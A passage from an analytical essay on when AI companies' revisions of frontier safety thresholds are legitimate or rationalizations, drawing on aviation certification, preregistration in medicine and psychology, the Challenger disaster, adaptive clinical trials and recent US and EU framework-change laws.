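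Both regulators can also accept an aircraft design that departs from the wording of a rule if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. EASA lists 33 findings of equivalent safety for the Airbus A380 and no exemptions.

The FAA may issue a special condition without first asking for comments if waiting would significantly delay deliveries of the aircraft. It then invites comments when it publishes the final condition, though by then they are less likely to change anything. The manufacturer still has to meet the condition before it gets a certificate.

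### The cost of keeping a wrong threshold

A company might refuse to revise a threshold because it wants to be seen to keep its word. This can do harm if the threshold is too high or too low, as the table shows.

| | The company keeps the threshold | The company can revise the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Too low** | Filters block legitimate research, launches are late, and people stop taking the threshold seriously | These costs end when the company raises the threshold, but it may raise it too far |
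| **Too high** | Dangerous models have no extra safeguards, perhaps until somebody is harmed | Safeguards start sooner, but only if the company looks for the mistake and accepts the cost of correcting it |

The limit once set for safe lead exposure turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of one leading authority in the 1930s came to determine that limit. Collingridge used the case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. Keeping the limit for the sake of consistency would have continued to expose people to unsafe levels of lead.

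AI companies have set capability thresholds both too low and too high. Anthropic later said that its 2023 threshold for models that can copy themselves was too low. OpenAI's original threshold for Critical cyber capability was so high that an extremely dangerous model might never have reached it.

A company has more reason to find needless safeguards than missing ones, because it pays for the needless ones itself, while outsiders bear most of the harm from missing ones. Suppose an industry has ten thresholds that are too low, which require needless safeguards, and ten that are too high, which leave dangerous models unprotected. If companies correct nine of the low ones and four of the high ones, seven mistakes remain, and six of them are thresholds that are too high. Revision has still made people safer, because there were ten such thresholds before. It would do much less good, or even harm,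 if the companies also loosened thresholds that had been right.

The difference in costs also affects how much evidence a company should need. Let p be the probability that a threshold is too low, L the cost of keeping it if it is, and H the cost of raising it if it was right all along. Raising it is worthwhile on average only if pL is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

p > H / (H + L)

If H is 99 times L, the company should be more than 99% sure before it raises the threshold, and it should lower the threshold if there is more than a 1% chance that the current one is too high.

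Nobody can measure H or L this precisely for an AI model. A company that always assumed a ratio of 99 to 1 would tighten its thresholds on very weak evidence. It might soon be unable to release anything, and might then abandon its policy altogether. But if a missed danger would do much more harm than a needless safeguard, evidence strong enough to justify tightening a requirement may be far too weak to justify loosening it.

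### How far does the aviation precedent apply to AI?

The FAA could see from the A380's design, without a failed test, that its rules were missing something. It proposed the slide condition a few months after the aircraft's first flight in April 2005, but the reason it gave was the position of the slides, which Airbus's engineers had chosen.

AI developers usually discover a new ability by testing for it. The same test result may show both that a requirement is missing and that the model would fail it if it were added. Whoever writes the requirement then knows which wording would let the model pass. The FAA could also face this problem if a late test revealed something unexpected, but it normally writes a special condition for a feature that the designer chose.

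It is also harder for an AI developer than for an aircraft maker to be sure that the list of novel features is complete, because the developer has no equivalent of the drawings that an aircraft maker can compare with the rules. Even with drawings, an aircraft maker may overlook how two features interact.

*Certified Safe* proposes a way to narrow this gap. Before training a large model, a developer would give a regulator its predictions of how the model's abilities would grow. The developer would test the model at intervals during training. If the results fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its predictions, and the regulator could require better security or pause training. Meanwhile, the regulator would draft the conditions for release and add special ones for unexpected abilities. For example, if tests suggested that a model would be able to use the internet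 by itself, the regulator might require it to obey the files that list which pages on a website automated visitors should avoid.

This would let the regulator write many of the requirements before the final tests, while the developer could still change the model fairly cheaply. It wouldn't help with abilities that appear only when customers connect new tools after release. *Certified Safe* itself names writing a comprehensive list of requirements and finding reliable tests for them among the main difficulties.

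The FAA also had an existing level of safety to match, which gave it some idea of what "equivalent" meant for an unusual slide. Without an agreed risk tolerance, an AI company that says a revised threshold is as safe as the old one has little to measure that claim against.

Speed is another problem. The slide condition took 384 days from proposal to effect, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. An AI regulator would need a faster procedure, or developers would have to wait longer. A developer should delay release until its requirement is ready, because a special condition does little if the product can go on sale without meeting it.

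Several parts of the precedent apply to AI despite these differences. A regulator can legitimately add requirements when it learns more about a product or when incidents happen elsewhere. The existing rules can stay in force while it writes the new ones. An outside body can decide on the changes even if the developer supplies most of the technical knowledge. The FAA also normally forbids changes to an aircraft between the manufacturer's own compliance checks and the official tests. AI regulators could do the same by testing the exact version that the developer plans to release.

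The aviation precedent gives much less support to a company that loosens its own requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against, about a week before the standard took effect. Under the aviation approach, it would have had to convince a regulator that something else made up for the lost protection.

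## When does revision become rationalization?

When a company loosens a safety requirement after a bad test result, it may have learned that the requirement was wrong, or it may have wanted to pass. The revision is a rationalization if the wish to pass caused it, even if the people who wrote it sincerely believe the reason they gave. Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart because the company publishes a reason in both, usually a plausible one.

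### Choosing among tests after the results are in

Suppose a model is over a capability threshold, and testers could reasonably check the threshold with any of five tests. Each test wrongly passes such a model 20% of the time. If the developer picks one test before seeing any results, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer sees all five results before deciding which test counts, it can find a pass unless the model fails every test. If the tests err independently, the model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer can find a pass about 67% of the time.

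Real tests rarely err independently. If testers prompt a model badly, for example, it will probably do badly on all of their tests. If the tests always agreed, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them. The middle column of the table assumes that half the time a shared flaw makes all the tests agree, and that otherwise they err independently.

| Tests to choose from | Chance of a wrongful pass, independent errors | Errors shared half the time | Tests always agree |
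|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 20% |

Even with this much overlap, being able to choose among five tests more than doubles the chance of a wrongful pass. The evidence for a single threshold can also be varied. Anthropic has used a staff survey, benchmarks and measurements of the pace of progress to judge how much AI had sped up its research, and these methods have different weaknesses.

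A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer can choose which test to report after seeing the results. Suppose a model under the risk threshold passes each test 90% of the time, a model over it passes 20% of the time, and the two cases are equally likely before testing. If the model passes a test chosen in advance, there is an 18% chance that it is over the threshold. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only a pass, the chance is 40%. An outsider who learns only that the model passed can't tell which figure applies.

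Running many tests does no harm in itself. If a model had to pass five independent tests, one over the threshold would pass all five only 0.03% of the time, but 41% of models under the threshold would be wrongly flagged.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Testers who get an alarming result look for mistakes in the test, as they should. Every test has weaknesses, so they usually find one, then repair the test or give it less weight. They have less reason to scrutinize a reassuring result. Even one set of results can often support several readings. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, slightly fewer novices finished all the core tasks with AI models than without them, but those with models did better at nearly all the intermediate steps. A company could honestly cite the completion rates as evidence that the models gave no significant help, and a critic could honestly cite the intermediate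 steps as evidence that they did.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr called a related practice HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. A researcher finds a pattern in the data and then writes the paper as if they had predicted it. That pattern can't contradict a hypothesis built from it, so readers believe the hypothesis passed a test that never took place. Kerr thought hindsight contributes to this, because people who know how a study turned out tend to feel they expected it. His article was mainly an argument, but other researchers have since measured how results differ when people have to commit themselves before seeing them.

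*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had publicly registered its main outcome in advance, while all 25 of the later ones had. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8%).

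Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to call one of these the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

The design can't show that registration caused the drop, because registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample. Anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the institute had become more involved in running its trials and that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for an added treatment to show a benefit. They ruled out the possibility that later trials compared new drugs with stronger alternatives, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

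Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

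Part of this gap probably exists because journals can't reject a registered report for a disappointing result. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they are less sure about. So the gap doesn't measure how much researchers adjust their analyses to get the answer they want. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan that nobody has to approve, has had more mixed results in psychology.

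Medicine shows what can happen when a plan is public but nobody enforces it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to report the outcomes they planned and to declare any changes. The team compared each of the 67 trial reports with the plan or registry entry from before the trial started. They counted declared changes as correct, because there are often good reasons to change an outcome.

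Even by this standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. One of the two, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

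The team did not judge why the researchers had made the changes or whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions. An earlier review that the team cites gives some indication, as in the eight studies that had looked into this, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. The team also added two outcomes to its own plan at the end of the project and said so in the paper.

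A frontier safety policy is more like an ordinary preregistration than a registered report, since the company publishes its plan but usually no outsider has to approve it. Publication still helps, because Goldacre and colleagues could find the discrepancies only because the original plans were public. But finding them took one to seven hours per trial, and telling the journals often changed nothing.

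### The Challenger launch

A standard can also slip gradually, without anybody choosing among tests. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986, a seal failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's boosters, and the design did not allow for hot gas damaging them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They studied the erosion, calculated that the ring would have sealed even with more of it, and accepted the damage. Later flights came back with worse damage. On one flight in 1985, a main ring failed to seal and the gas began to erode the backup. NASA then formally restricted launches, but waived the restriction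 for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each time, the engineers compared the new damage with damage they had already accepted, so they came to see a former warning sign as an expected part of flying. Vaughan concluded that the engineers had mostly followed the rules, with written analyses and formal reviews, and that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

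Small increases in accepted risk can quickly compound into a large increase that no single review approved. If each of eight reviews accepts a risk 20% higher than the previous review did, the final risk is 4.3 times the original.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, partly because this would add a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice. Suspicion of late changes in general can therefore be dangerous when a change would add protection.

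Vaughan's account reconstructs one disaster in detail. It can't show how often accepting an anomaly leads to harm, because anomalies that turn out to be harmless attract much less attention.

Anthropic's early record contains a much milder example. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
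- It had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the required sixfold buffer.

Anthropic responded to the missing elicitation by keeping track of such gaps. For the other three shortfalls, it changed or clarified the policy, for example by lengthening the testing interval and dropping the fixed buffer. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

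Anthropic disclosed all of this itself and judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is probably true of the models it had in 2024. It also argued that longer intervals would prevent rushed testing, but it added three months when an extra week would have covered a three-day delay. If a company regularly revises its rules to match what it did, it can change a rule by breaking it first.

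### Questions to ask about a revision

One test of a revision is when the reason for it became available. If the company wrote the reason down before it saw the result, it can't have chosen the reason to suit the result. If the reason rests on new information, such as an accident at another company, that information explains the timing of the change. A revision is most suspect when the company could have given the same reason earlier but gave it only when the requirement was about to become a burden.

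Loosening a rule deserves more scrutiny than tightening it, because companies usually gain from looser rules and so are more likely to be convinced by arguments for them. Stricter rules still deserve some scrutiny, since a company can use them to justify continuing its work. For example, OpenAI announced new controls for Astra when it reported that the model might be Critical, and then continued the work that met those controls.

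Imagining the opposite result also helps to distinguish revision from rationalization. Suppose a company disregards a test in which its model broke into a network, because a setup error had made the task too easy. Would it have disregarded a reassuring result if an error had made the task too hard? Outsiders can't know what it would have done, but they can check whether it criticises reassuring tests as severely as worrying ones.

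The remaining question, which comes from the philosophy of science, is whether the revision adds any new constraint. Scientists often save a theory from an awkward result by adding an assumption. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that this is legitimate if the changed theory predicts something new that people can check, and ad hoc if the assumption only explains the problem away. In the 1840s, for instance, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Le Verrier's assumption rescued the theory after the awkward result, but it also led to a new prediction that could easily have failed.

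A revised safety requirement is more credible if it adds a commitment the company could fail to meet. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) let the company show its complete Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could see them. It also required the company to disclose publicly when a published report contains redactions. Anthropic noted that its previous report already met this standard, so the new requirement added little risk of failure.

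The table applies these questions to five revisions. The column on the opposite result is blank for revisions that tightened the rules, because a company rarely needs to rationalize restricting itself.

| Revision | When was the reason available? | Direction | Likely after the opposite result? | New constraint? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | After a year of experience with rushed tests | Looser | Unclear | None tied to the change | Doubtful, but minor |
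| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical cyber threshold covers "many" hardened systems instead of all software | Before OpenAI rated any model High for cybersecurity | Stricter | – | Yes, models can reach the threshold sooner | Passes |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes more insiders | Months earlier, but Anthropic acted about a week before the standard applied | Looser | Probably not | None | Fails |
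| Anthropic, February 2026: no implied promise to pause, but regular Risk Reports | Partly in 2023 (competition), partly later (slow regulation) | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Probably not | Yes, the reports | Mixed |
| OpenAI, August 2026: compulsory monitoring of training for its most capable models | After the Hugging Face breach | Stricter | – | Yes, at a cost of about 20% more computing | Passes |

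OpenAI's monitoring rule passes most clearly. Constantin reports that it covers all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it applies to many models besides the one that caused the alarm. Outsiders could in principle check whether the monitoring was running.

The May 2025 change does badly on every question, but that doesn't prove bad faith. People often think hardest about a rule when it is about to apply to them, and they may honestly conclude then that a lower standard is enough. The same pattern could also come from self-deception. The questions identify revisions that need a better explanation than the company has given.

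Whether the February 2026 rewrite was a rationalization depends on how much the Risk Reports constrain Anthropic. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind after reading the August report, which contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But he also wrote (as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A new report doesn't compensate people who took a job or supported a policy because of the old promises.

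Clarifications can be harder to judge than open changes. Anthropic says readers pointed out that its February threshold for automated AI research could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April the company confirmed that it meant the rate of improvement, which is harder to double. The clarification took effect five days before Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, so the company probably already had some results for that model. However, the chosen reading fits the threshold's stated purpose of detecting runaway progress, and Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November.

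The May 2026 change to the threshold for new biological weapons raises a similar difficulty, because a narrower definition can describe one danger more accurately and still leave out others. Anthropic said the revised wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. Mowshowitz accepted that a model replacing scarce human experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that the new wording covered only that route to a weapon.

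### Should a company honour a threshold that now seems wrong?

Mowshowitz argued in August 2026 that companies should honour a threshold even when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, because that is the purpose of a commitment. He expects people to rationalize when they are in a hurry to release a model, and wants companies to make real sacrifices to set a good example. He would still let them loosen a rule on good evidence, because otherwise they would have to write weak rules from the start. But he thinks they should need much stronger evidence than they do now, especially when a decision is pending.

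His argument holds even if companies usually judge well. Suppose a company thinks on ten occasions that a threshold shouldn't count, and it is right eight times. If it honours the threshold every time, it suffers eight needless delays and avoids two dangerous releases. Honouring the threshold is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than four times as much harm as a needless delay. For models that could help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio is probably far higher.

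The main reply is that a rule the company won't follow misleads the public more than a rule it has openly changed. Governments may put off legislation because they believe a company will stop voluntarily, and employees may stay for the same reason. Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's open change partly because it was honest. Karnofsky also plays down the role of these policies as permanent promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says one of their original goals was to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. A policy can do that for several years even if the company later changes it.

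This is a strong argument against keeping a written rule that the company no longer intends to follow. It is a weaker defence of the company for abandoning the rule, because the company could also have avoided misleading people by keeping its promise. Any company that abandons a rule can make the same argument.

Some readers no longer expect companies to follow these policies to the letter. Mowshowitz still takes the policies seriously, but no longer literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it is technically under. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem to be good decisions about which models to release. People who read the policies this way are less likely to be misled by a rule that is no longer in effect, but they are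 relying on the company's judgement at each release.

Openly changing a rule also helps the public more when the company announces the change early. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, it had not yet faced the situation that it said would make pausing counterproductive, so governments and critics had some time to respond. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, they had about a week.

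## What rules for changing requirements keep revision honest?

Medical researchers often need to change a trial while it is running, and they may gain a great deal from a good result. Regulators allow such changes, provided the researchers planned them before seeing the data. AI companies could follow the same rule when changing their capability thresholds, although the law currently requires much less of them.

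### Clinical trials that change as they go

In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers respond to early results in ways they wrote down beforehand. They may stop early because a drug clearly works or clearly doesn't, enrol more patients, or drop the weaker of two doses. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance asking researchers to specify in advance when they will look at the data, how they will act on it, and how they will adjust their statistics for the extra looks.

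Checking results repeatedly and stopping at the first success makes a false success more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers declare success if the p-value falls below 0.05. If they check the data once, they have a 5% chance of a false success. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, the chance is about 14%. A common remedy, which O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979, keeps the overall chance at 5% by setting a very strict threshold at first and relaxing it later. With five checks, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first, 0.0013 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. An AI developer who repairs a test, runs it again and stops at the first reassuring result has the same problem, and usually nobody limits the number of attempts.

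Large trials also have an independent committee read the early results. The company and the doctors running the trial usually don't see them, so they can't design changes around those results. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments added and dropped drugs under such rules. It started in March 2020 and found within about three months that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives.

The rules fail if the regulator accepts a different argument for approval once the results are known. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, because a planned early analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then showed a benefit from the high dose in one trial and none in the other, and Biogen applied for approval. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers accepted the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it in 2021 anyway, because it reduced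 protein deposits in the brain. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The early prediction may have been wrong, so a ban on all unplanned changes would have been too strict. But a third trial could have settled whether the drug worked.

### A change plan for a medical device

A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally needs a new FDA review. This rule works badly for AI software, because its makers want to retrain it as they collect data. A 2022 law lets them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another review. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in 2020, for software that helps nurses take ultrasound images of the heart.

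The FDA's 2024 guidance divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, the maker of software that flags possible bleeding on head scans might list one change, retraining on images from two more brands of scanner. The protocol would explain where the images will come from, how the maker will retrain the software, and how well the new version must perform on scans not used in training. If the new version missed more bleeds than the old one, the old one would stay in use. The assessment covers the risks of each change and of all the changes together, which guards against small changes adding up to a large one.

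A counterpart for a capability threshold might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Head-scan software | Threshold for help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the plan allows | Retraining on images from two more brands of scanner | Adding tests, giving testers larger token budgets, correcting documented grading errors |
| Changes that need a full review | A new use, such as finding tumours | Raising the amount of help that counts as significant, or excluding a type of attacker |
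| Protocol | Compare both versions on unseen scans | Apply the old and new rules to several earlier models; the new rule must flag every model that the old one flagged |
| If the change fails | The old version stays in use | The old rule stays in force |
| Assessment | Effect on missed bleeds, by type of patient | Which earlier models would change sides, and which attackers the rule would no longer cover |

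Replacing a saturated test with a harder one would usually fail this protocol, because the old test flags nearly every recent model and the harder one would flag fewer. Even if the developer has a good reason for the change, it loosens the rule, so it should go through a full review.

The comparison with medicine is limited because nobody can check whether a model would have helped an attack that never happened. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient was bleeding, so a device maker can check its software against the truth. An AI developer can show only that a new rule is at least as cautious as the old one on the models where it has compared the two. It could also write its list of allowed changes so broadly that almost anything fits, which is why the FDA has to approve a device maker's list.

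Pistillo reports the criticism that frontier safety policies lack clear mechanisms for regular updates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal purposes, contains part of a change plan. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. If it wrote those conditions precisely and published them, outsiders could tell whether one of them led to a later revision.

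### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains part of SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" probably means that a developer with no such criteria can still comply.

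According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", a term the law doesn't define, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Because the deadline comes after the change, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The company must also publish a separate report on a new model by the time of release, which might reveal the change sooner.

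New York's RAISE Act largely copies these rules. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It has the same annual review and 30-day deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must publish its framework and "comply with" it. A new state office can also make rules, and might use them to define a material modification.

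The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must describe their process for updating their framework, reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and keep a changelog that explains how and why it changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it. The office therefore sees changes sooner than the American public does, but still after the company has made them.

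| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties began or begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline after a material change | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the AI Office |
| Reasons required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

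The American figures, from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and BillTrack50, are small for the companies involved. According to Davis Polk, New York and California both define a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million. Even a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

None of these laws sets a standard for how good a justification must be. A company that knowingly published a false reason might break the rules against misleading statements, but one that sincerely believed a convenient reason would not. California legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030, which might have tested such reasons, but they dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

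The legal duties may also not cover the companies' most important promises. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from its legal document. Anthropic says that it deals with SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks" and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Either company could probably loosen its voluntary document without making a material modification to the legal one. No enforcement action over a changed framework appears to be public as of early December 2026.

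### Rules a developer can adopt for itself

The easiest rule to adopt is to keep a public changelog, which is more useful if it preserves the old wording. Anthropic's archive of former Roadmap goals shows each goal as it was first written, so readers can compare the result with the original goal. They can also see, for example, that when Anthropic set its goal for finding jailbreaks, it had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it.

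Changelog entries can still be too vague to check. In its April 2026 entry, Anthropic describes its changes as mostly clarifications but also mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. A better entry would give the old and new wording and name any model whose status might differ between the two.

Advance notice gives outsiders time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any advance notice. OpenAI can publish changes to its Frontier Governance Framework up to 30 days after they take effect. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice in May 2025, its narrower security standard could not have taken effect until mid-July. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard when it activated ASL-3, or delay the model.

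A developer may have to act faster than that in an emergency, but usually to add protection. It could therefore let one safety officer tighten a rule immediately, but require notice, outside review and a board vote to loosen one. What counts as loosening can be unclear, especially when a company calls a change a clarification or combines it with stricter rules elsewhere. A workable test is to count a clause as looser if any imaginable model would have triggered safeguards under the old wording but not under the new, even if other parts of the policy improved. Under this test, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite loosened its rules on pausing, even though it also added Risk Reports.

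Anthropic has adopted a weak form of this asymmetry for its Roadmap, saying it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". But these goals are not binding, and the statement doesn't cover capability thresholds. OpenAI's conditions for loosening its safeguards apply only when it does so in response to a rival.

Banning developers from loosening requirements while a model awaits a decision would remove the most obvious temptation. But a large developer nearly always has a model awaiting a decision, so the ban, taken literally, might forbid loosening altogether. In aviation, the rules for an aircraft normally depend on when the manufacturer applied for approval. Similarly, an AI company could apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. It would still need a fixed definition of when training starts, because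 otherwise it could relabel further training of an existing model as a new model.

The people who approve a change should not profit from it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs the Trust's explicit approval for a Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous too. Changes to the policy don't need that approval, so the company can loosen a rule over the Trust's objection. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives material changes "for oversight", which may not include the power to block them.

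Held-out tests limit a developer's freedom to choose among results. An outside group writes a test, keeps it secret, and runs it once after the developer has settled on a revised threshold. In the earlier example of a developer choosing among five independent tests, adding a held-out test that is wrong 20% of the time cuts the chance of a wrongful pass from 67% to 13%. If a shared flaw makes all the tests, including the held-out one, agree half the time, the chance falls from 44% to 17%. The held-out test helps less when the outside group uses the same methods as the developer. It also loses its value once the developer learns what is in it, so each revision needs a new one.

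The table shows how much of this the two companies' published rules contain.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public changelog | Yes | Yes, for material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Notice before a change | Can be none | None required |
| Higher bar for loosening | An aim for Roadmap goals | Only when responding to a rival |
| No loosening while a model awaits a decision | No stated rule | No stated rule |
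| Approval by people without a stake | The Trust is consulted | Board-level oversight |
| Sealed test after a revision | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| External review | Required for some Risk Reports | Optional |

### External review and its limits

Anthropic has the more detailed rules on external review. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody conducting the review can have a close personal relationship with anyone there. The Trust approves the reviewers. They receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers say whether they disagree with the report's conclusions and whether the information Anthropic withheld from the public matters to that disagreement.

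Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. So if a company decides that its model falls just short of the threshold, it doesn't have to have that judgement reviewed. METR reviewed the August 2026 report even though Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold, and since April the Trust has been able to demand a review. But the requirement would be more useful if it also applied whenever a company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

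The reviews also focus on risk more than on the rules themselves. The August Risk Report has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including the revised thresholds for AI research and new biological weapons. Reviewers can comment on that section, but the latest change took effect 37 days before the report came out. To check a revision, reviewers would need the draft wording and the test results before the board votes.

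Reviewers have to respect confidentiality, but redactions make it harder for people who can't see the full evidence to judge a dispute, as happened when METR reviewed Anthropic's research threshold. A reviewer could still publish a verdict on each changed clause, such as "this clause is looser, and the redacted evidence supports the change", without revealing the evidence.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary monitoring can do much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared METR's role with the supervision of banks. Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair objection to relying on reviewers to stop a bad revision, because a company can publish their criticism and make the revision anyway. Reviewers' criticism can still hurt a company that does this,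 especially one preparing to sell shares.

### Waiting periods

Much self-serving revision happens in a hurry, so a compulsory delay might help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, and a waiting period. According to the passage that Lifland quotes, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying the same idea with its own 14-day wait.

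Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, welcomed the proposal but wanted a longer wait. It estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. It estimated that a 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Companies might avoid a real waiting period by releasing many modest upgrades, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable.

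Those forecasts measure how much a wait slows AI progress. What people can finish between seeing a result and having to act on it matters more for revising requirements.

| Task | Time needed | Within 14 days? | Within 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon evaluation | At least one or two weeks | Barely | Yes |
| Comments from Anthropic's external reviewers | Up to 30 days | Probably not | Yes |
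| Laboratory sessions in the 2025 wet-lab trial | Eight weeks | No | Barely, with no time for setup or analysis |
| The A380 slide condition, from proposal to effect | 384 days | No | No |

A 60-day wait would therefore leave time for an outside review and public comments, while Anthropic's 14 days would barely leave time for a careful test. Neither is long enough for a trial that could settle whether a model helps novices make a weapon.

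The proposal also applies only to using a model for AI research. A company could sell the model to the public during the wait, so thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons would need a separate delay before release. Without one, the company would still be revising those thresholds while customers waited for the model.

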